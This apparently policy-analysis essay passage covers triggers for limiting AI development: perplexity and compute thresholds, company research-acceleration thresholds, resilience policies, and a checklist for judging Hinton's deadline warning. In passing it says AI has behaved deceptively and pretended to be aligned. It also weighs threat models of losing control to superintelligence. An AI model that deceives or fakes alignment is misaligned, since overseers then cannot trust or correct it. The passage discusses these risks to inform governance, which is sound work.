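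OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested using perplexity, a measure that has remained useful so far and is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, quote his idea of "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for publishing its own figures, which let competitors see where it stands.

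But perplexity can miss large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, and they could also look for better training methods while they waited. Larsen and his co-authors add that companies could game the measure. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would presumably score worse at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit would be better than nothing, though other ways of slowing development would work better.

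Kaplan likewise treats loss as a useful research tool, but one with drawbacks that a full set of limits would have to offset. Triggers based on computing power have a similar weakness, because companies can now build some leading models with less of it. As backslashN points out, this is a problem for proposed treaties that would rely on inspecting large computing clusters.

#### When the warning is late or unclear

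Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research, which is met when AI's help doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." In a safety document published a day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

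Both statements can be true, since one is about a company and the other about a model. But a law that applied only to "a model that doubles the pace of progress" would not have taken effect, even though the company believed it had reached that threshold. The speed-up is also hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that a regulator could not have told whether the speed-up had reached 2.

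Measurements from inside the companies could give an earlier warning than tests of finished models. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, September 2026) describes Anthropic's proposal to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. Outside checks matter because a company that wants to avoid a policy trigger has a reason to report a number just below it.

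People may also ignore a trigger once it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what someone might have written in 2020, such as a commitment to pause if AI ever behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. AI has since done so, and companies have not paused. Nobody had made this commitment, but the example shows how a condition that sounds alarming in advance can seem normal once it arrives. A law with an automatic consequence would be harder to explain away than a company's policy.

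*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes an international treaty on the same principle. A critic replies that countries would be racing toward disaster and trusting themselves to stop in time. That criticism is fair if the buffer is small, but with a large buffer countries would stop well before the point of danger. They would still need a way to check on one another.

### Preparing for damage

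Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means acting in advance so that accidents and attacks do less damage whenever they come. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay sorts such policies into four groups. Three are "no regret" policies, such as protecting a free press and other foundations of democracy, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The fourth group, which includes publishing powerful models openly and having several regulators instead of one, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

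Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses the early internet as an example. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software makers paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and released fixes faster. The paper concedes that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds brought down major websites. For biological weapons, it recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

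Governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Protecting hospitals, schools and power grids takes legislation, money and several agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Resilience is therefore a poor choice for a government that needs to act quickly, which is a good reason to start early.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes when society can build resilience. A new capability is very expensive at first, but the cost of copying it falls quickly, so a law can't keep it from criminals forever. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread to criminals an "adaptation buffer," when everyone knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could rebuild their defenses, and health agencies could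 stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by forecasting the capability sooner. Anthropic created such a buffer when it let software makers use Mythos Preview but kept it from the public.

These buffers are getting short. In 2025, Toner wrote that it often took only a couple of years for a capability to move from a world-class computing cluster to a good laptop. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That is long enough to patch software, but not to pass a law with an eighteen-month lead time or build a vaccine factory, so most of the preparation has to happen before the buffer begins.

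Toner also says that a trigger can work for automated AI research, because only the few companies at the frontier need watching. Hacking skills call for resilience instead, because they will spread to thousands of people and no trigger on the largest models will stop that.

The most serious objection is that some losses can't be repaired afterward, as a hospital's records can be restored after an attack. People who have permanently lost control to a superintelligence can't pass a better law the following year. Toner accepts this. She proposes her strategy for misuse by people and feels "much less sanguine" about using it against an AI takeover. She also doubts that it would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

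Narayanan and Kapoor answer that strict control has dangers of its own. If only a few companies may build powerful AI, a single theft or failure could defeat the whole system. Some control measures would also give AI more autonomy and access to data, which is what a dangerous superintelligence would need. These are good arguments against relying on control alone, but they don't show that resilience would be enough if a superintelligence were built anyway.

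Another problem is that they advise governments to pursue the fourth group of policies cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a powerful model after thousands of people have downloaded it. While the date is uncertain, it makes sense to be slower about publishing the most capable models than about anything in the other three groups.

### How to read a deadline

Officials will keep hearing deadlines while they do this work. The checklist below applies seven questions to Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 warning that perhaps one year was left to set limits on AI.

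| Question | Hinton's warning |
|---|---|
| Is it a forecast of arrival, a forecast of risk, or a deadline for action? | A deadline for action |
| What exactly is supposed to arrive? | Apparently AI that builds better AI, though he reportedly gave no threshold |
| How likely is it by that date? | No figure, only "perhaps" |
| Where does the date come from? | Unclear |
| How long would the proposed measure take to work? | Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take eighteen months after passage, longer than the year he allowed |
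| What would count as a miss? | Unclear, because limits set in 2028 might turn out to be too late or might not |
| What does a mistake cost in each direction? | Needless off switches if he is too early, and possibly a permanent loss of control if Congress wrongly ignores him |

The last answer may justify an off-switch law even though the second, third and fourth are so weak. Those three would matter much more if he were asking Congress to halt AI development.

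An advocate can answer most of the questions in a few sentences. They might say, "I think there is a 15 percent chance that AI will be doing AI research without people by the end of 2027. That is my own estimate, and if it hasn't happened by 2030, I was probably too pessimistic. Inspectors take eighteen months to hire and train, so please start now. If I'm wrong, you will have paid for some inspectors you didn't need yet."
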